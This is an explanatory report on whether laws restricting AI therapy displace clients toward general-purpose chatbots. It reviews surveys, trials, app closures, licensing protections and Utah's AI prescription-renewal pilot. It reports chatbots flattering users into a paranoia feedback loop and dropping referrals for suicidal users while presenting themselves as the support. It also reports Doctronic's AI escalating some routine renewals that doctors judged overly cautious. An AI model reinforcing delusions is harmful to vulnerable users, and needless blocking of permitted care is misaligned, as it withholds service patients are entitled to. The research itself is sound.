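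People with severe problems often use chatbots alongside professional care. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people selected for high need. Almost 95 percent had received a mental health diagnosis at some point, just over half had thought about suicide in the previous year, and most were connected to professional care. For these people, the immediate concern is whether the chatbot and the therapist give compatible advice. In the young people's survey, 63 percent of those who used chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody, so a therapist may not know about the chatbot's advice.

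Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help if they had suicidal thoughts. Participants were less likely to intend to use a chatbot than to turn to professionals or to friends and family. Those more inclined to use a chatbot were not found to be less inclined to see a professional, as would be expected if chatbots were replacing therapists, but a sample of 58 could easily miss a moderate relationship. They were less inclined to turn to friends, after adjusting for general willingness to seek help. The study measured intentions, and people in a crisis may act differently.

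A chatbot can also persuade someone to see a professional. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 chatbots kept recommending outside help after a user refused it. In 2,550 scripted conversations, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended outside help at first, but they varied widely in how long they continued. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten.

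The chatbots that stopped urging outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Persistence may not help much either, because only 2 percent of the replies that urged outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. Because the user was scripted, the results don't show how often real people follow a chatbot's referral. But they give some reason to doubt that a client who moves to a chatbot will soon return to a therapist.

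### Why people choose a chatbot

In the survey of people with high needs, 27.7 percent said they had turned to AI because they did not think their concern was "serious enough for professional help". These people would probably not have called a therapist under any rule. They may also be wrong about how serious their concern was, since half the sample had recently had suicidal thoughts. One participant gave a different reason, that AI had explained things in a way no therapist had.

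McBain and colleagues suggest that young people value the low cost, speed and apparent privacy of chatbots. Their survey did not ask for reasons, so this is their interpretation. It is plausible and fits the objection that chatbots would have attracted many people whatever the rules on therapists.

The reasons may be different for legal questions, where the alternative to a chatbot is often no help at all. In the New York debt cases that Upsolve wanted to help with, most defendants never respond to the suit. If a defendant who would not otherwise have responded files an answer with ChatGPT's help, no lawyer has lost a client. The woman in the Nippon case, by contrast, dismissed her lawyer. Damien Charlotin's database of invented citations includes many people without lawyers, but courts ruling on false citations rarely say whether the person could have afforded a lawyer.

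Online discussions provide examples but not rates. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and their comments from the second half of 2025. One commenter was nearly certain that a cousin's former partner was getting both legal and therapeutic advice from a language model during an expensive custody dispute. This is a relative's suspicion about an opponent, and even if correct, it does not show that the former partner would otherwise have taken a lawyer's advice.

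Court records could provide better evidence, because they usually show whether each party has a lawyer. Researchers could check whether more people represented themselves after chatbots became popular, especially in cases where lawyers are expensive. That would measure the appeal of chatbots rather than the effect of a rule, because lawyers may generally use any AI tool they like and face no strict limit comparable to Nevada's limit on therapists.

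### Ash's departure from Illinois

On 24 July 2025, HIT Consultant (2025) announced that the app Ash was available free to the public after 18 months of development and testing with 50,000 people. Axios found that by 6 August people in Illinois could no longer set up a profile. The first notice to them was mildly worded, saying that the state was still working out its policies and that "we've decided not to operate in Illinois" in the meantime.

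By September, according to Newsday, the notice included a request to email legislators along with its complaint about unregulated chatbots. Slingshot AI competes with those chatbots, so it had a commercial reason to call them dangerous. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois regulator, replied to such criticism that "therapy is more than just word exchanges" and requires empathy and clinical judgment. His reply is an argument for keeping Ash from offering therapy, but it does not address where Ash's users would go.

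Few people lost access to Ash. One user wrote in a letter published by Cities 92.9, a local radio station, that about 1,500 Illinois residents had used the app. If young people in Illinois resemble those in the rest of the country, the first national survey implies that about 200,000 of them had already asked AI for mental health advice. Even if every Ash user had switched to ChatGPT, they would have added less than 1 percent to that number. The law may matter more for people who would have joined Ash later, since the app had only just opened to the public.

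Earkick, which reworded its chatbot's description, kept operating in Illinois under the state's law. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called the law "very muddy". Ash was in a weaker position because it had advertised itself as the "first AI designed for therapy". In slides later presented to the FDA, Slingshot AI described Ash as a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. A count of withdrawals will miss companies that only change how they describe their products.

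It will also miss products that never reach the market. Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory is testing a therapy chatbot called Therabot, told Newsday that Illinois offers developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective. If careful developers avoid the state for that reason, potential users will go without their products and never see a notice about it.

### Why Woebot closed its app

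Woebot's closure involved product law rather than professional licensing. The chatbot launched in 2017 and guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), the company raised more than $100 million and obtained the FDA's "breakthrough" status in 2021 for a separate product to treat postpartum depression. That status gives a company closer contact with the agency during development but does not permit it to sell the product. The company retired its main app on 30 June 2025.

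Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, blamed its shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that these were already problems before the company considered adding generative AI. Generative AI created another problem because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products based on large language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something new that would avoid the FDA.

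The FDA had not ordered the app off the market, however. Woebot had offered it to the public for eight years without authorisation, as a non-prescription product. The company lacked an affordable way to sell its chatbot as a proven treatment, which insurers might have paid for. Product law therefore seems to have undermined Woebot's business plan, whereas Illinois's law threatened Ash with fines for offering its existing service.

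Competition is another likely cause. According to STAT's longer report, as quoted in the blog post *the woebot obituary*, the closure was also "hastened by the new wave of conversational artificial intelligence". Woebot's replies were largely scripted, while ChatGPT could respond much more flexibly and was free for many people. A company is less likely to pay for expensive clinical trials if its potential customers already have a free alternative.

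If the FDA's requirements were the deciding factor in the app's closure, product regulation removed a specialised tool and may have sent its users to general-purpose chatbots. If users had already left for ChatGPT, looser requirements might not have saved the app. Woebot's monthly user numbers would help to distinguish the two explanations. A steady decline after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would point to competition, while stable use until the closure would strengthen Darcy's account.

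Some of the users who lost Woebot had been introduced to it by their health system. Clinicians at Akron Children's, an Ohio hospital system, had recommended it to adolescents who showed signs of depression or anxiety at annual check-ups. Virtua Health in New Jersey had offered it to adults who were waiting for an appointment or already in therapy. If these patients replaced Woebot with ChatGPT, they moved from a tool their clinicians had chosen to one their clinicians might not know they were using.

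Companies may also close products because they no longer trust them. Joe Braidwood, co-founder of the therapy app Yara AI, shut it down in November 2025. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes his view that when someone truly vulnerable seeks help, "AI becomes dangerous. Not just inadequate. Dangerous." Lazzaro's *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (2025) also attributes the closure to his safety concerns. Rules may have contributed, since AllMind's summary of the article, published under the same title, also lists the Illinois ban and hesitant investors among his reasons. Braidwood's decision complicates the claim that a purpose-built tool is always safer than the chatbots its users turn to.

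### Measuring what professionals do unofficially

Researchers cannot measure therapists' unofficial use of AI by asking only whether they use it. A therapist who uses her clinic's approved note-taking software and one who pastes a client's history into a personal ChatGPT account would both answer yes. Researchers also have to ask which tool they used, for what task and whether anyone had approved it.

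Even those questions can mislead where the rules are unclear. A Nevada social worker who uses AI to help with an assessment may believe this is allowed, because the state's social workers' association has told members so, although the law's text suggests otherwise. She would not describe her use as unofficial. A therapist who knows the law better would have more reason to lie, so a simple comparison of answers might suggest that strict rules work when they have only made therapists more secretive.

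Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment, which estimates how many people have done something without identifying them. One group of therapists reads four harmless statements, such as "I see some clients by video", and reports only how many are true. A second group does the same with a list that adds a fifth statement, "I have used an unapproved chatbot for ideas about a client's treatment". If the first group averages 1.9 true statements and the second 2.15, about 25 percent of therapists have probably used an unapproved chatbot this way.

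Running this experiment in Nevada and Vermont would be especially informative. Nevada forbids therapists to use AI for treatment ideas, while Vermont allows it if they review the results. Lower total use in Nevada would mean that the rule deters some therapists. If more of Nevada's therapists used personal accounts, that would mean the rule also led some to hide their use. Repeating the experiment over time would help rule out differences between the two states that existed before the rules.

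Cases of lawyers citing invented decisions are a poor substitute for such data. They show that lawyers used AI carelessly, but lawyers can also be careless with software their firm has bought and approved.

### A study that could measure displacement

The surveys by McBain and Ueda and their colleagues do not compare states before and after a therapy law. McBain and colleagues surveyed young people before and after the Illinois act took effect, but a sample of about 1,000 would normally include only about 40 people from Illinois, so an estimate of 19 percent could be off by 12 points in either direction. They found no significant differences between regions, but Illinois is only one part of the Midwest.

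A better study would use the laws' different start dates. Illinois and Nevada restricted therapists in 2025, while Maine's and Colorado's laws took effect in July and August 2026. Researchers could compare the two pairs of states while only Illinois and Nevada had laws in force, then check whether any change seen there also appeared in Maine and Colorado after their laws began. A new version of ChatGPT reaches every state at about the same time, so it could not easily produce that pattern.

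Published lists of states with AI therapy laws disagree. Ruder counts seven states that ban AI therapy chatbots, including Colorado and Maine. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts six states with laws on AI therapy, leaving out those two and adding Utah. The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026) groups Utah with Illinois and Nevada as the first to act. Utah regulates chatbots but does not limit therapists' use of AI, and Tennessee restricts only claims. Researchers should therefore group states by what their laws require.

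The comparison states may also have changed their rules. Moen found that eleven states have laws requiring companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users in crisis to help. If those requirements make people use chatbots less, a comparison with these states would exaggerate the effect of a therapy law. The study would need comparison states without either kind of law, or enough states to estimate the two effects separately.

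Researchers could separate the effects of Illinois's two rules by comparing psychologists' clients with psychiatrists' patients. The ban on companies offering therapy made Ash unavailable to everyone in the state, but the limits on therapists' use of AI do not apply to psychiatrists. If chatbot use rose more among psychologists' clients than among psychiatrists' patients, the limits on therapists would be a likely cause. Because psychiatrists' patients tend to be more seriously ill, researchers should compare changes in chatbot use between the groups rather than levels of use.

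Downloads would be a poor measure of the result, because many clients already have ChatGPT on their phones. A client who starts asking it about panic attacks adds nothing to the download count. The study would need to measure several things:

| What to measure | Where the data could come from |
|---|---|
| How many clients leave therapy | Insurance claims, and clinic records for clients who pay cash |
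| How many of them turn to a chatbot | Repeated surveys of the same clients, and their usage logs if they agree to share them |
| Whether clients who leave do worse | Symptom questionnaires, and hospital visits for self-harm |
| Whether the rule helps clients who stay | The same health measures, and list experiments with their therapists |

AI companies could add monthly counts of mental health conversations in each state. They would have to use the same definition throughout because the result depends heavily on it. If a model wrongly flagged some conversations, the errors would matter less when comparing states than in a national estimate, because similar errors in every state would largely cancel out.

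In the earlier hypothetical comparison of two states, only 3 percentage points of the rise in chatbot use looked like displacement. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need to survey about 6,700 clients in each state before the rule and another 6,700 after it, or nearly 27,000 people in all. Following the same clients over time would reduce that number. With only two states, a local event such as a large clinic closing could still distort the result, so researchers would want to spread the sample across many more.

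## Whether general-purpose chatbots are worse than what they replace

Even a perfect count of the clients who moved to chatbots would not show that moving harmed them. That depends on what the chatbot replaced, which could be any of four things:

- a professional
- a professional who also uses AI
- a purpose-built tool, such as Ash
- no help at all

Most trials compare using a chatbot with getting no help, which is the comparison most likely to favor the chatbot. Very few compare a chatbot with a professional, although critics of rules on therapists rely mainly on that comparison.

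### Chatbots and no help

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers trained on example therapy dialogues. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that the trial enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. About half received Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks, while the rest waited eight weeks for access. Scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire with a range of 0 to 27, fell by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group.

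*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) notes considerable evidence that trials exaggerate how well therapy works when they compare it with a waiting list, although the reasons are unclear. Staff also monitored Therabot's users, intervening 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and correcting 13 inappropriate responses, according to CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from a Dartmouth research centre. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that no generative AI was "ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

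Another trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT itself with 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. Over three weeks, one group had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, a second had nine sessions with ChatMind, a purpose-built therapy app, and a third got nothing. The trial ran from November 2024 to early 2025, when free ChatGPT accounts used GPT-4o.

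In a larger trial, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, gave distressed Israeli students 12 weeks of Kai, a purpose-built chatbot. All three trials used the PHQ-9:

| Chatbot | People in the trial | Length | Extra improvement over no treatment, in PHQ-9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 | 4 weeks | 3.5 |
| ChatMind | 147 | 3 weeks | 2.7 |
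| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | The same 147 | 3 weeks | 2.5 |
| Kai | 977 | 12 weeks | 1.9 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the chatbots, because Therabot's users were more unwell and had more room to improve. The ChatGPT result is also fragile. Kuta and colleagues did not preregister that comparison, about 37 percent of participants skipped the final questionnaire, and the improvement was smaller than the 3.3 points usually considered clinically important. ChatGPT did not clearly improve anxiety or general well-being.

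Other studies found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which a year's access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports on a London trial that offered the chatbot Wysa to patients waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. But only 76 people took part and 30 of them dropped out, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

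Pooling the trials gives a small average benefit. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which generative chatbots reduced depression by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That would be about one point on the PHQ-9 if scores varied as much as they did among the Israeli students. A more cautious calculation could not rule out zero effect on depression, and there was no clear effect on anxiety. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, which pooled a different set of trials, found a larger benefit for depression, 0.40 standard deviations, but almost none for anxiety.

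Adults with mild depression who would otherwise get no help are therefore probably no worse off with a chatbot, on average, and may feel slightly better for a few weeks. The trials are much weaker evidence about people in danger, because Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders.

### Chatbots and purpose-built tools

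The trials have not shown that purpose-built tools work much better than ChatGPT. If they did, losing one would be a serious harm. In Kuta and colleagues' direct comparison, ChatMind's users improved by only 0.19 points more than ChatGPT's. The plausible range for that difference ran from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's, so the trial could have missed a difference almost as large as the whole benefit of either chatbot.

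*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which general-purpose models corrected biased thinking better than therapeutic chatbots did on 67 percent of the measures. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, found that chatbots worked better than little or no help. They showed no reliable advantage over other conversational programs, but that finding rests on two comparisons.

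Purpose-built tools may have more of an advantage in their safeguards. Before Woebot closed its app, it tested a generative version against a scripted one. In *Safety and User Experience*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues, who all worked for the company, randomly assigned 160 adults to the two versions for two weeks in October 2023. The generative version used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4. Users never dealt with the model directly, because the software screened each message for signs of danger and checked each reply before showing it.

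Users were about equally satisfied with the two versions. The generative one described the user's problem correctly 98 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the scripted one. The researchers read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave a diagnosis or medical advice. The worst reply they reported was a cheerful message telling a hungover user that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". The trial did not measure whether either version relieved depression or anxiety.

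Kai goes further, because licensed clinicians review conversations its software flags as risky, and they can step in. A Kai user who moved to ChatGPT might notice no change in mood but would lose the clinicians' oversight. A three-week trial of low-risk adults is unlikely to detect that loss, since few of them would need a clinician to intervene.

### Chatbots and professionals

Shoshani and colleagues also compared Kai with face-to-face group therapy. After 12 weeks, Kai's users had improved by 2.1 points more than the therapy group on a 21-point anxiety scale. But anxiety rose about as much in the therapy group as on the waiting list, so Kai outperformed a therapy that was not reducing anxiety. Group therapy did help with depression, and Kai's lead on that measure was only 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant by the researchers' test. The trial did not include individual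 therapy, the service most displaced clients would lose.

AI has worked almost as well as a therapist in a narrower role. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a study of online cognitive behavioural therapy for social anxiety, in which participants received feedback from either a therapist or an AI. Participants expected to improve more with the therapist, but their anxiety fell almost as much with the AI. They were following an established form of treatment, however, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT at home has to work out what to ask for.

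In late 2024 and early 2025, Wang, Keedy and colleagues showed 150 members of the public and 23 therapists answers to real questions from an online forum, without saying that AI had written some of them (*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, 2025). Both groups found the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama clearer and more supportive than those from therapists, but 74 percent of participants said they would rather go to a human therapist if they needed support.

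*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers scored chatbot sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbots did well on empathy but struggled to adapt techniques to the individual. That weakness matters in the insomnia example, where six hours in bed is good advice for one client and dangerous for another.

None of these trials makes the comparison that matters for Nevada's rule, between a client whose psychologist uses AI and a client who uses ChatGPT alone. Both clients might start from the same suggestion, so the result depends on what the psychologist does with it. Suppose a chatbot's suggestion is wrong for 10 clients in 100. If the psychologist catches seven of those errors but wrongly overrules two good suggestions, five clients get bad advice instead of 10. If she approves everything without reading it, her clients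 are no safer than people using the chatbot at home. Researchers could measure how often psychologists miss bad suggestions and how often they overrule good ones, and Nevada's legislature would need those figures to know whether its ban protects anyone.

### Why a good diagnosis may not reach the patient

In medicine, AI can now outperform doctors on difficult written cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study published in *Science* on 22 October. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians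 47 percent.

Simulated cases leave out most of what can go wrong between a patient and an adviser. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions or hide things that embarrass them. They may also ignore the advice or be unable to afford a recommended test. MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system, also asks its own questions, whereas someone using a general-purpose chatbot usually decides what to mention.

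In an experiment by Bean and colleagues, language models given the full description of a case named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. Members of the public who described the same cases to the same models in their own words identified one less than 35 percent of the time. The models, which included GPT-4o, dated from 2024. Current chatbots may be better at asking follow-up questions, but higher scores on written cases cannot establish that. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with real users to find out.

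Someone with insomnia who does not know that a past seizure matters has no reason to mention it, but a competent psychologist would ask about it. Whether ChatGPT is a poor substitute may therefore depend more on whether it prompts users for this history than on its information about sleep.

### Suicidal users, flattery and delusion

Safety tests go out of date quickly, so tests of current models are the most useful. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots with a simulated suicidal user who refuses outside help. Nearly every first referral named a specific service, such as a crisis line. The chatbots included five pairs of consecutive versions, and in every pair the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, the newer version stopped after about half as many refusals.

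A chatbot that stops repeating a referral may still check on the user's safety. The four Claude models rarely urged outside help again, but they asked about safety in almost every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7 percent of replies. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. They tested the models without the extra instructions and safety systems that consumer apps may add, so ChatGPT on a phone could respond differently.

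A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing too readily. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already think. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can create a feedback loop in which a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, the user becomes more certain, and the chatbot then responds to the stronger claim.

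Researchers ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had assigned the chatbot personas, some of which encouraged paranoia, so the simulation shows how such a loop could work but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Two of the researchers also report similar patterns among patients with emerging psychosis or mania in British clinics. A therapist might question a client's suspicions, or notice that the client has stopped sleeping.

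A chatbot's agreement with its users matters more if they act on what it tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. So users do not accept all the advice they get, but a fluent argument for a bad idea could still persuade them.

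The evidence on longer use is mildly discouraging. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who discussed emotional issues with an AI for a month had slightly worse emotional health afterward (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics, but the researchers had not assigned topics at random. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that Character.AI users who kept using chatbots for companionship later had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. However, only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and unhappy people may have been more likely to keep using a companion.

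Nobody knows how common serious harm from chatbots is. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers that listed 22 ways chatbots could damage mental health. The reviewers acknowledged that the rates of flattery and invented facts, and their effects on users, remain unclear. The chatbot harm rate in the displacement model, u, is therefore still a guess. So is the rate for the services chatbots replace, since therapists harm some clients too.

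### What a licence supplies besides accuracy

Even if ChatGPT's advice were as good as a psychologist's, a client who switched would lose legal protections that come with the psychologist's licence.

Conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal protection that covers confidential conversations with a licensed psychotherapist. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot force a licensed psychotherapist to reveal what a patient said in confidence during treatment. The therapist in that case was a social worker, and the Court extended the protection to her partly because the state had licensed her. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in July 2025 that a court could require the company to hand over users' ChatGPT conversations. A parent who discusses drinking with a chatbot during a custody dispute could later have those messages used as evidence.

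A professional also owes each client a duty of care. A psychologist must meet the standards of the profession and cannot abandon a client in a crisis. The duty can extend to other people. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Courts have not settled what duty OpenAI owes a user who asks for advice, which is one of the issues in the lawsuits over ChatGPT.

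A harmed client can sue a psychologist for malpractice or complain to the licensing board. OpenAI has far more money than any psychologist, so a client who won a case against it could expect to be paid. But winning against OpenAI would be harder, because the law on its duties is much less established than the law on a psychologist's. A complaint to a licensing board is usually free, and the client doesn't have to prove an injury. Lawsuits and complaints both depend on the client recognising bad advice.

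Product rules could supply some of the same protections:

| What a psychologist's client has | What a product rule could require |
|---|---|
| Confidential conversations | Limits on storing, selling and sharing chats; protection from courts would need a separate change in the law |
| A professional with a duty of care | Testing before sale, and trained staff who respond to signs of a crisis |
| Someone to sue | Clear liability for harmful advice, backed by compulsory insurance |
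| A board that can discipline the professional | A regulator that takes complaints and can order changes or withdraw the product |

Europe has gone furthest on liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets people claim for medically recognised psychological harm. Claimants must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though courts can presume either in some difficult cases.

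Some of these protections conflict. If a rule requires staff to respond to suicidal users, someone has to read private messages. Therapists face a similar conflict, but a therapist who breaks a client's confidence already knows the client and can judge how serious the threat is. A reviewer who sees one flagged conversation has much less information.

### Which clients would be worse off

The premise that displaced clients end up worse off is strongest for a suicidal teenager who has been seeing a therapist. The therapist can ask about a plan, call the parents and arrange emergency care, whereas a chatbot mostly depends on the teenager to follow its referral. Since September 2025, OpenAI has offered alerts to parents whose children show signs of acute distress, but only if parent and child have linked their accounts. For someone with mania or psychosis, a chatbot that reinforces delusions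 could be worse than no help.

The claim that general-purpose chatbots are worse than what they replace is weakest for an adult with mild depression who cannot get an appointment. The trials suggest a small benefit at best, but the chatbot would not be replacing a therapist. If the same adult gave up a good therapist for ChatGPT, the trials would offer little reassurance, because they did not test that switch.

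The comparison also depends on the task. Asking a chatbot how sleep restriction works carries little risk, but following its schedule for reducing epilepsy medication could be fatal. A New Yorker who would otherwise ignore a debt suit may gain from a chatbot's help. A parent who replaces a competent lawyer with a chatbot in the middle of a custody case has much more to lose.

Two rules with the same diversion rate could therefore have very different effects. A rule that mainly moves adults with mild insomnia from a clinic's AI tool to ChatGPT may do little harm. A rule that drove the same number of suicidal teenagers away from their therapists could lead to deaths.

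## Regimes that combine licences and product rules

Legislators, regulators and AI companies have tried or proposed four ways of combining professional licensing with product regulation. They can license the AI system, license the firm that runs it, limit a product to people with credentials, or put duties on any chatbot that does a profession's work. Only the last is meant to cover general-purpose chatbots.

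### Licensing the AI system like a clinician

In November 2025 Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and three colleagues proposed licensing generative AI much as states license doctors. According to Penn LDI's summary of the proposal, device regulation works best for a narrow tool from one manufacturer. A generative model can do many clinical tasks. One company may build it, another fine-tune it and a third add plug-ins, which leaves nobody clearly accountable.

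Under the proposal, an AI system would go through stages like those of a medical career:

1. It passes tests of defined competences, the equivalent of national board examinations.
2. It works under supervision in accredited health systems, as a doctor does in a residency.
3. It receives a licence that lists its permitted functions, its patients and its degree of independence.
4. Its developer repeats updated tests every year and reports how it performs with patients.
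5. A board investigates complaints and can demand changes, suspend the licence or revoke it.

Liability would depend on how independently the system works. Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for high-risk functions, while developers would become liable for low-risk ones that the system performs largely alone. Bressman and colleagues would prefer to create a federal licensing board, but would let the FDA test systems before sale and state boards handle discipline.

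The company behind a medical AI system has something to lose if its licence is suspended, even though the software itself does not fear this as a doctor would. Suspending one licence would also stop every copy of the system at once. The case for examinations is weaker. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, accepts that passing a board-style exam is no longer meaningful, because a model can do well on test questions and still invent facts or flatter real patients. A company can also replace the model behind its product overnight, so a yearly test could leave patients with an untested system for months.

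Two organisations that campaign for wider use of AI have drafted much more permissive bills. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, would make companies that run clinical AI a new type of licensed health care provider. ALEC, which writes model bills for state legislators, has a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* with nearly the same text. The draft becomes official ALEC policy only if its board approves it.

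New companies would normally spend two years on a provisional licence, during which the state could limit how many patients they served or require doctors to check their work. If the regulator missed its deadline, usually 90 days, a company could automatically get a temporary provisional licence by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. A general rule restricting what licensed AI may do would need six votes on a nine-member board. Clinicians would hold four seats and experts in fields such as health technology and AI another four, so the experts could block any such rule by voting together.

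The Cicero Institute justifies its bill with the displacement argument, that people will use AI for health care either inside the regulated system or outside it. But the bill does not cover most AI use outside that system. It requires no licence for AI that only provides information, or for AI that suggests treatments for chronic or non-critical conditions and leaves the decision to the patient. For example, ChatGPT could recommend six hours in bed to someone with insomnia without a licence.

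Licensed AI could still draw people away from general-purpose chatbots if it offered something those chatbots cannot, such as a prescription or a service that insurers pay for. That would reduce displacement for some medical care, but less so for talking therapy, where ChatGPT can offer a similar conversation at little or no cost.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's pilot with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions, is the closest thing to a working licence for an AI system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office can relax a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees, but that this does not license AI companies to practise a profession. Bressman told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, "whether or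 not we want to call it that" (republished by ABC News as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

The service opened in January 2026. A patient confirms their identity and answers questions about their medicines and medical history. The chatbot checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription and can then renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days. The 191 drugs on the original list included psychiatric medicines and birth control. The chatbot may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

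The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of supervision:

- In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
- In phase two, the AI issues renewals and a doctor reviews them soon afterwards.
- In phase three, doctors check a random sample.

According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors were originally going to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The state has since tightened the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can advance. That makes sense, since 250 renewals of blood pressure drugs reveal little about antidepressants. But 250 cases are still few for detecting rare errors. Even if none of them contained a serious mistake, the true rate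 of such mistakes could plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97 percent of cases. Doctors thought 31 percent of the AI's clinical escalations were overly cautious.

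The method behind the 97 percent figure favours the AI, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. A second doctor might have questioned some of the approvals too. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged the information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem that the AI had never asked about. Utah has started an independent review. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals, which would reduce unnecessary escalations but might let through more mistakes.

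About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also acknowledged that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The office had planned to measure most benefits in later phases, so the agreement rates cannot show whether patients took their medicine more reliably.

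On 20 April, early in the pilot, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the service to be suspended immediately, complaining that it had heard about the agreement only after the launch. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to look for side effects and new drug interactions and check that the medicine still works. Patients who renew without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years.

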